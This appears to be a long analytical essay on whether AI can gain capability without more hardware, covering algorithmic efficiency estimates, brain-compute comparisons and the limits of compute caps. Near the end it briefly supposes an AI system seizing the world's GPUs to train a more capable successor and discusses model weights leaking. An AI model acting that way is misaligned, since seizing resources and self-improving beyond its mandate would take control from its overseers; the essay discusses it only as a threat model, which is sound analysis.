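All these estimates assume that one number can describe both people and machines. Two LessWrong posts try to build such a scale from far more tests than the five exams above. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* starts from a statistical method that ranks AI models by a common capability factor, then enters groups of human experts as if they were models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the approach to nine levels of human expertise, from an average person to committees of specialists. Both posts place groups of people on the scale, but neither directly gives the number of SDs per tenfold increase in compute.

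The first post says that a single axis works only approximately. The single-axis fit in the second post leaves out tests that are easy for people but have been hard for AI, such as the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Including them would presumably place people higher relative to the models. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a related problem with linear scales, which rank older, narrow AI below people even when it beats them at a particular task, because it can do so little else.

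AI models can therefore improve rapidly on one test and still be weak elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI now masters within months some tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The percentage of correct answers is a clear unit, but a test that only specialists can answer is a poor measure of the gap between an average person and a specialist, because the average person would score close to zero.

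## Do AI systems with the same compute differ as much as people do?

AI systems trained with the same compute differ roughly as much as people do. Each year, developers need about a sixth as much compute as the year before to train a language model of a given ability. Two models trained a year apart with the same compute should differ by something like 0.9 human standard deviations (SDs), while two people picked at random differ by 1.1 SDs on average. But the sixfold figure is very uncertain. Part of the gain comes from better data, and some methods help only with a great deal of compute. A single small change to a training run usually makes little difference.

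A developer can train two AI models with the same number of operations, change the method for one of them, and test both. This comparison isn't possible with people, because nobody can give one person's brain another person's way of thinking.

### Effective compute, step by step

Researchers express the value of a better method as the amount of compute it saves. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers:

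- In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations.
- In 2026 it trains a better one with improved methods and 3 × 10²⁵ operations.
- It knows how performance rose with compute under the 2025 methods, and calculates that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model.
- 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) = 3.3, so the new methods need 3.3 times less compute.

The new model's effective compute is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the old model's. Extra hardware accounts for a factor of 3 and better methods for a factor of 3.3.

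To measure this over several years, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to compare models that had taken different tests. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, on which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. They then used the formula

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family had four models trained by the same recipe, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in capability. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

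Leading models gained 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods account for a little over half of their progress. But the yearly factor depends heavily on k, which varied between the model families. The factor is 4 with the k for LLaMA 2 and 20 with the k for LLaMA 3.1, and the uncertainty range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Redwood Research estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 1.2 human SDs. If that is right, a sixfold gain is worth about 0.9 SDs, and the range from 1-fold to 50-fold a year corresponds to zero to 2 SDs a year.

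*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, based on the models that had reached each level with the least compute so far. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match their capability with less.

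The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* describes an older case. On a test of common sense, Gopher, a model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of their compute, and nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains why. This is only one test, and the commenter says an AI model wrote most of the comparison. If the commenter is right, developers working at the same time got very different results from the same compute, which is closer to the comparison between people.

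### Kaplan's figures

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that were the best available.

Outside researchers usually estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so most of these Claude models used at most five times as much compute. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a fivefold increase adds only 0.27 units of capability. GPT-5, released in 2025, was already 1.05 units ahead of GPT-4, and the best models of 2026 are stronger still. Compute in the final training run can therefore explain only a small part of the gain.

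The word "most" allows exceptions. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan also compared models before and after the last stage of their training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training strengthens whatever worked. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

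| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss after pretraining, yet their final scores differ widely. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores below o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Similarly, the student who learned to repeat 79 digits improved enormously while his brain stayed much the same.

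However, models with the same loss can differ in total compute. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, and OpenAI said that it used ten times as much for o3 as for o1. Models like o1 and o3 also use more compute per question because they reason at length before they answer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the scores come from tests run under different conditions. The figures show that pretraining is a poor guide to a finished model's ability, but not that total compute is a poor guide.

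### Gains that appear only at scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They did not have enough data to test this assumption, and it may be badly wrong.

Suppose two methods produce equally many errors at 10¹⁶ operations. With each tenfold increase in compute, errors fall by 15 percent under the old method and by 20 percent under the new one. To match the new method at 10²⁰ operations, the old one would need 31 times as much compute, and at 10²⁴ about 960 times as much. Developers who scaled up from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ over ten years would appear to make enormous algorithmic progress even if nobody invented anything, while a small laboratory still working at 10¹⁶ would gain nothing from the new method.

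*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of these gains by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The largest of these models had 29 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, which are loosely comparable to the strengths of connections in a brain.

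At that scale, the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Including published estimates for those that could not be tested, the total reduction was a factor of less than 100.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 8 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the amount of compute typically used for training in 2023 and estimate a 352-fold reduction. A better balance between model size and the amount of data reduces the compute needed another 3.7-fold, and this gain also grows with scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88 percent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

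The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation far beyond the models they trained, and their reconstruction reaches only 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000. The 2024 study judged this kind of scale-dependence negligible, but it relied on published models, in which better methods and larger budgets tended to appear together, so their effects are hard to separate. Even a small controlled experiment is better evidence on this point.

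Davidson accepts that some methods work better at scale but thinks this barely distorts estimates that compare models from consecutive years. In the example above, the company could also train a smaller model with its 2026 methods and 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match it, the true gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. These numbers are also invented, and Davidson calls on AI companies to publish real ones.

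This matters for step 3 of the argument, which contrasts organization and algorithms with power. The Transformer is a better algorithm largely because it makes better use of additional compute, so its advantage doesn't come from the algorithm alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until there is enough compute to use them. Yudkowsky similarly inferred from human evolution that extra brain tissue became more valuable as the brain's algorithms improved.

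### Better data and stronger teachers

A model can also improve at fixed compute by learning from better material. Max H's version of the argument allows for this, since it includes the learning curriculum. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets in which the researchers reported a tenfold gain in efficiency from their own carefully selected text. Most older collections of web pages were within threefold of each other in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2026 article by Patel and Han with a stronger claim in its title, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

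Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The new model may need little compute, but only because someone already used much more to train the stronger one. Similarly, a student can learn calculus in a few months because others have already invented it. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, so their sixfold estimate should mostly exclude gains from distillation.

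The compute for one training run also leaves out all the experiments used to develop its methods. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that compute serves customers, but the total shows that a single training run is a poor measure of how much compute a company uses.

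Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the role of experiments:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With four times the research compute and the same labor, progress would be 4^0.45, or about 1.9, times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but researchers clearly need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Kaplan's two statements are therefore compatible. A better algorithm lets a developer do more with the same training budget, but finding it can take a lot of compute.

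### How much fits in a model of fixed size?

Comparing models with the same number of parameters, rather than the same training compute, is closer to comparing brains of the same size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures ability per parameter and finds that it rises rapidly. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, says it doubles about every 3.5 months. Li's example is that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on a standard test. That is only a tenfold gain in three years, or a doubling about every 11 months, whereas doubling every 3.5 months would give a gain of more than a thousandfold.

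Some of this gain comes from longer training. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on seven times as much text takes seven times as much compute but doesn't make the model larger. Progress per parameter is therefore faster than progress at fixed compute.

Li also found that recalling facts still takes almost as many parameters as it used to. The study tested models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure, such as the year a minor institution was founded. Nobody can work out such a date by reasoning, so a model without access to other sources has to store it. Storing one of 500 possible years takes about 9 bits (2⁹ is 512). Earlier studies found that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

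Across 93 models with published sizes, the number of parameters explained 91 percent of the variance in factual knowledge. If the number of parameters needed for the same knowledge had halved every 3.5 months, models of a given size would have answered about 15 percentage points more of the questions correctly each year. They actually improved by about 1.6 points a year, which could be due to chance.

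The test may exaggerate the importance of size. Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which tends to strengthen the link between size and score. Li also chose the questions to resist compression. But the basic distinction between procedures and facts seems right. A better method can fit procedures, such as reasoning and following instructions, into fewer parameters, while unrelated facts take up space whatever the method.

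The distinction resembles the one between fluid and crystallized intelligence, although nobody knows whether brain size limits how many facts a person can learn. A small model that can look up facts doesn't need to store them all.

### Luck and settings

People with similar upbringings still differ, so it would be useful to know how much AI models differ when developers train them in the same way. Before training, a computer fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the data. A number called the seed determines both the random numbers and the order of the data, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds are a little like identical twins.

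Indirect evidence suggests that the seed has little effect on a model's average error. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Gundlach and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. If the seed mattered much, single runs would be scattered around the curve and forecasts would often fail. But two models with the same average error could still differ on particular skills.

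Changing one part of the method also has a small effect. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach the same performance. Common schedules for changing the learning rate during training made almost no difference. Most other changes, including those to the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. At Redwood Research's rate, halving the compute needed is equivalent to less than 0.4 human SDs, though that rate comes from much larger models.

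The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 22-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes together gave only 8-fold.

Poor settings can hurt performance far more than good settings can improve it. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with one older optimizer when the model processed more than 128 examples at a time. They also cite a study in which the same optimizer, with the right settings, nearly matched the modern one. This fits Grace's example of rocket cars, where a single fault can ruin a good design. It gives little support to Max H's claim that small changes to an AI's architecture or learning algorithm would bring large gains, except where the existing settings are poor. The Transformer brought a large gain, but it was a new architecture rather than a small change.

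### A general factor in language models

Studies that give many language models the same tests are the closest parallel to the research on brain volume and g. Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Gignac and another researcher also proposed a correlation of 0.40 between brain volume and intelligence.

Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews the study, a general factor explained 66 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with around 40 percent in people. The factor correlated with the number of parameters at 0.54, so size explained about 29 percent of its variance, whereas brain volume explains roughly 8 percent of the variance in g. Extra parameters helped most among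 the smaller models.

Other studies disagree on whether there is one factor or several. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single component explained 90 percent of the variance in five tests, but in only 19 models.

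A general factor could arise in models without any single ability behind it, as Thomson showed for people. Developers with larger budgets can afford more parameters and data, which tend to improve results on every test. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models are much less informative than 591 unrelated people.

The AI and human studies differ most in the range of sizes they cover. The models Li used to relate knowledge to size had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, a 12,000-fold range, while healthy adult brains differ less than twofold in volume. The formula that corrects correlations for narrow samples can be used in reverse to estimate how strong the correlation between size and knowledge in AI would look if models varied as little in size as brains do.

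Suppose that one SD of model size is a factor of 3, and that the correlation of 0.54 holds for size on a logarithmic scale. The SD of brain volume is 7.8 percent, which is 0.071 times as large on that scale. With u = 0.071, the formula gives

0.071 × 0.54 / √(1 + (0.071² − 1) × 0.54²) = 0.05.

Model size would then explain about 0.2 percent of the variance in general ability, much less than brain volume explains in people. Increasing parameters from 135 million to 1.6 trillion makes an enormous difference in AI, but someone who studied only those models would see almost none of this effect. Similarly, the low correlation between brain volume and intelligence doesn't show that brain size hardly matters.

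## What follows for AI on limited hardware?

AI can probably gain a great deal of capability without more chips or electricity (step 4 of the argument), but differences between people are weak evidence for this. Human brains show that some physical system can support a capable mind on about 20 watts. They don't show that computer chips can match this, and we can learn little from them about what it would take to train such a system or discover how to build it. Better evidence comes from AI itself, where new methods have already cut the compute needed for a given ability many times over. A cap on compute would still slow progress, and a cap on chips would also limit how many copies of a system could run at once.

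### Running, training and discovery

Running a finished system takes power, roughly 15 to 20 watts for an adult brain. Training turns an untrained system into a finished one. For a brain that uses 17.5 watts for 20 years, this takes about 3,000 kilowatt-hours, or about $300 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Discovery is finding a design that can be trained at all. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's design. Finding one for AI takes researchers' time and the compute for their experiments.

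A laboratory with few chips might be able to run a system that it could never have trained, or to train one only because somebody else had published the method.

The brain's wattage is a poor guide even to the power a machine will need to run. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky gives an example of an obviously absurd inference: because the brain uses 20 watts, human-level AI should too, and it should arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Neurons use energy to pump ions across membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors, so their power use is largely unrelated.

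Electricity is also unlikely to be the main obstacle to running a single system, though it could be for a billion copies. In a discussion under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes calculates that a system whose chips needed 1,000 times as much energy as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts and cost about $2 an hour in electricity, which is less than the minimum wage where he lives.

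### How much compute would a human-level system need?

Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* summarizes a 2020 study by Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

His main method is to count the signals that pass between neurons:

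- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
- A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal.
- Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

A second method starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which is better understood than most of the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. However, the retina does more than detect edges and motion, which is all Moravec allowed for. Neural networks that predict its output more fully seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second. Scaling up from those figures raises the estimate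 for the whole brain to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰.

The brain's energy use can also set an upper limit on how many operations it performs per second, if every operation erases at least one bit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 17.5 watts could erase at most about 6 × 10²¹ bits a second. But this limit is millions of times higher than most other estimates, and the brain uses much of its energy without computing anything. As Byrnes points out, a nerve fiber uses energy along its whole length just to carry a signal.

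Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10 percent. In 2020, ten chips costing about $10,000 each could reach 10¹⁵ operations a second, but no computer in the world could reach 10²¹.

The range is so wide because neuroscientists can't reliably measure how a neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones while an animal is behaving normally. They also don't know which processes inside a neuron matter for thinking. Scaling up one detailed neural-network model of a single neuron to the whole brain would give about 10²¹ operations a second, though much of that detail may be unnecessary.

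### Can one gaming computer do it?

Byrnes puts a 75 percent probability on a single high-end gaming computer from January 2023 being enough to run an AI as capable as John von Neumann at human speed. The computer's graphics processing unit (GPU), an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. Most AI systems run on GPUs, though usually on more expensive ones. The estimate is for about three years after people have widely learned how to build such an AI, so it excludes the work of discovering how to build it.

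He starts from Carlsmith's method but uses the lower end of the ranges, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second with one operation for each. He then argues that even this estimate is too high, perhaps by a factor of 100, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100, but he illustrates the principle with a laptop, which can multiply two numbers almost instantly but would take far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

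A later addition to the essay gives the real example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz computers could run software that imitated it well enough to play its games, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz machine. Estimates of AI's computing needs that are based on imitating neurons might also be too high, because exact imitation can take much more computing power than doing the same job.

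Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, even though it has 100 trillion synapses. In June 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who is said to have memorized at least 9,000 books. He kept his probabilities the same because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

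The correction seems more important than that. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of its own memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second. It could read through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes would not fit on the card, and even if they did, the card could read through them only 10 times a second. The design might still work if, as Byrnes suggests, each thought uses only a small part of what a person knows.

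Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both neuroscience and GPU programming, makes a stronger objection in the comments. A GPU reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, but most of the brain's connections are idle at any moment. Including the idle ones in the calculation would take about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The GPU would also have to fetch every connection from memory, so one brain-sized network would need around 100 GPUs. Cannell accepts that the brain may hold much less information than its synapses could store, but he thinks compressing a network makes it slower to use.

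The table shows how much the estimates depend on the method. The last row comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where 108 people had estimated the compute that human-level AI would need five years after it was first demonstrated.

| Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Retina, counting only edge and motion detection, scaled up | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Retina, as imitated by neural networks, scaled up | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
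| Signals between neurons, cautious assumptions | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Signals between neurons, low assumptions | at most 10¹⁴ |
| The same signals on GPUs, with idle connections included | about 10¹⁷ |
| Median of 108 forecasters | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

According to Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a single GPU from 2021 was fast enough to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network, and because each connection the chips fetch can serve many copies of the system at once, they could run about 1,000 copies, each using a kilowatt or less. On this view, a human-level system needs only about one GPU per copy when many copies run together, but someone with only ten GPUs could not run even one copy at a useful speed. Byrnes thinks one GPU is probably enough, so he and Cannell agree closely on how much hardware a large population of AIs would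 need but disagree about the minimum needed to run a single useful system.

### The cost of training

At Byrnes's 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain's training over 20 years of childhood and education takes about 6 × 10²² operations, a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. About 300 RTX 4090s running at full speed could perform the brain's total in a month if they could share the work.

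Cannell's estimate is higher, at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, because he uses 32 years and allows for the brain's idle connections and slow memory. In 2023, he estimated that training GPT-4 took perhaps 10²⁵ operations, so by his figures leading developers had already reached that scale.

Byrnes notes that training takes far more computing relative to use in current AI than in brains, and he can't fully explain why. An engineer's brain does about 20 times as much computing by age 20 as it does in one year of work. For language models, the forecaster Holden Karnofsky put the same ratio at several hundred million. If future systems learn as brains do, someone with enough hardware to run one will nearly have enough to train one. If they learn as language models do, training will still take far more computing than running a single copy.

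A childhood may also be a misleading comparison because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain structure and its rules for learning. Estimates of all the computing done by animals' brains over evolutionary history exceed 10⁴⁰ operations. Nobody thinks engineers would have to repeat that whole search, but it is unknown how much of its result they still have to find. Byrnes expects they have little left to find, because a person's genome is too small to hold much detailed design.

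### The cost of discovery

Moravec scaled up his estimate of the retina's computation to get 10¹³ operations a second for the whole brain, and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Supercomputers had reached that speed by 2008, but nobody knew how to make them think. Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that the hardware an AI needs depends on how much its builders know, so we can't derive a fixed hardware requirement from biology.

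A more careful forecast went wrong for a related reason. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used several comparisons with biology to estimate the compute needed to train human-level AI, and her "Bio Anchors" report pointed to the 2050s. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient a year, while Alexander cites a rate of 200 percent, a tripling. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

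Alexander adds that keeping only the comparison with a human brain barely changes the forecast. By his figures, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, so underestimating the brain's compute tenfold would push the forecast date back by only about a year, whereas an error in the rate of algorithmic progress compounds every year.

Comparisons with biology were little help to Cotra in estimating that rate. *Open Thread 422* relays a reader's observation about how she judged that the AI of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than a brain. She drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, however much algorithms had changed in between.

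In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argues that language models lack a fairly simple learning method that the human cortex uses, and he expects the largest gains to come from discovering it. Once a system based on that method does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence might take only another 0 to 30 person-years of work and a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. But he also says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the method without finding it, so discovering it could take far more money than training a system that uses it.

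In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, Byrnes withdrew his earlier claim that language models would "plateau" and said he would have underestimated what they could do. He still expects a different kind of AI to overtake them.

### How far can algorithms replace hardware?

Yudkowsky thinks that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than a brain uses. His main reason is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person recognizes in half a second must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps each second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible.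 A chip may therefore need little computation for some tasks that take the brain an enormous amount.

His other reason is that biology is inefficient, especially at things that evolved recently. He estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, and assumes its "software" is also far from the best possible.

Yudkowsky has suggested that people might eventually run human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, though he thought it could take a hundred or a thousand years to get close. He added that a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286 chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts the second claim because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows about the world.

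Cannell replies that the brain is already close to what physics allows for its size. He estimates that it performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules each. If it were a million times more efficient, each operation would use less than one electronvolt, which is roughly the energy needed for one reliable on-off switch. But a synaptic operation is closer to a multiplication, which takes far more than one switch. He concludes that no conventional computer could do the same work on a millionth of the energy.

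He also rejects the argument about speed. A modern chip has around 100 billion transistors, and a program that runs one step at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. This is why AI has moved to GPUs, which perform many operations at once, much as the brain does.

These points concern how much energy a given computation takes, and they leave open whether a mind needs that computation. *Brain Efficiency* says that it does not directly address the efficiency of the brain's software. Cannell does so in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, where he argues that evolution arrived at similar brain circuits in several separate lineages and engineers then arrived at neural networks, so there is probably no vastly better design within easy reach. Capability would then depend on total compute multiplied by an efficiency that improves only gradually. He compares this to video games, where programmers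 soon used the full potential of each new console, and nobody will ever run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari.

Chess shows that the brain is sometimes a very poor guide to the compute a task requires. Programs that beat every human player use networks with fewer than about 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2018 that science might be similar, and that a mind no smarter than a crow but designed for research could outdo people at it. Cannell answers that a small network is enough for board games because their worlds are tiny. The real world is much larger, so the example may not apply to science.

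Recent evidence supports part of each position. According to figures Alexander cites, better algorithms account for nearly half of the yearly growth in effective compute, which fits Yudkowsky's view that better methods can replace a lot of hardware. But the gains have come steadily and through neural networks trained at enormous scale, as Cannell expected. As of February 2026, Alexander had seen no sudden change of approach like the one Yudkowsky thought would make compute forecasts useless.

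A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* points out that the brain's efficiency would not make AI safe, since a superintelligence could "make a brain the size of a factory". That is true for a developer with unlimited resources. But if Cannell is right about brain efficiency, a developer with few chips could not match such a system on its limited hardware.

### What differences between people add

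None of these estimates uses differences in ability between people. Carlsmith, Byrnes and Cannell count synapses and signals, and their numbers would be the same if everyone had equal ability. Byrnes relies on what people have in common, describing humanity as 8 billion copies of one brain design, any of which can learn a new job without a redesign.

Differences between people add evidence that performance can vary at roughly the same power, but this evidence extends at most to the level of the best human. If someone three standard deviations above average owed the whole advantage to better brain organization, which is a generous assumption, the advantage would be worth about 300 times as much compute at Redwood Research's rate of 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If AI developers reduce the compute they need sixfold each year, they achieve the same saving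 in a little over three years, and they have measured these savings in machines.

The human figure is also less useful to an engineer. More intelligent people may owe part of their advantage to having fewer faults, which would not help an AI that lacks those faults, and the comparison provides no evidence about ability beyond the human range. It does count against one strong reading of Cannell's position, that physical efficiency fixes what a mind can do. If that were true, people whose brains use energy at similar rates would not differ in intelligence as much as they do.

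### What a cap on compute would restrain

A limit on the number of chips restricts how many copies of a system can run. Someone with 10,000 GPUs could run 10,000 human-level workers if each worker needs one GPU, but only 100 if each needs 100. The limit also restricts speed, since developers can split a system's work among more chips to get answers sooner.

Limited hardware would slow research too, because people need compute to test new methods. Under the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress, a laboratory with the same staff but a tenth of the research compute would advance at about 35 percent of its former speed. Methods whose benefits appear only at large scale might never be discovered.

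Cannell gives the clearest example of hardware limiting the speed of AI progress. To improve itself, an AI system would have to train a successor. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which could together perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If human-level AI takes 10²⁶ operations to train and the next level takes ten times as many, a system that seized all of those chips still could not train its successor within a week. The stock is much larger now, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who can use only a small part of it.

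### What it would not restrain

A cap on training compute limits capability less than it appears to, because training methods keep improving. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ operations and the compute needed for a given ability falls by the same factor each year. The second column shows how much compute today's methods would need to match a model trained at the cap three years from now. The third shows how low the cap would have to be by then to keep capability at today's level.

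| Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent of the limit after three years | Limit that holds capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Sixfold | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²² |

Both rates come from years when research compute was growing quickly, so progress under a strict cap would probably be slower. Even so, a fixed limit would provide only temporary safety, which is why Max H expected that legal limits might have to keep falling. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can change that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Models above the threshold are not banned, but they carry extra safety duties.

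Lowering a limit on training compute gets harder as it approaches what ordinary people own. If Byrnes is right that a human-level system takes about 6 × 10²² operations to train, the limit would have to be below that, and a few hundred gaming cards could exceed it within weeks. By early 2023 Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to individuals. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such systems once the method is known, so he thinks knowing where all the large data centers are would help only slightly. Restricting the research would mean policing people who experiment with toy models and publish their results online, which he considers too unlikely to be worth discussing. If Cannell is right, training takes at least 10²⁴ operations, and even a single system needs a large cluster, which inspectors could find much more easily.

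Large developers would still have stronger systems than small ones under either estimate. Byrnes argues that this is little comfort, because some dangers depend on a system's absolute capabilities. An AI able to design a new pandemic virus would be dangerous even if a stronger AI existed elsewhere, unless its owners used the stronger AI to protect everybody.

A cap on training also doesn't restrict systems that already exist. Copying a trained model takes almost no compute, and adapting it to a new purpose takes far less than training it from scratch. Byrnes expects the files of any powerful model to leak eventually. After that, only a limit on the chips that run the model could restrict the number of copies. If one gaming computer can run a copy, people already have those chips at home.
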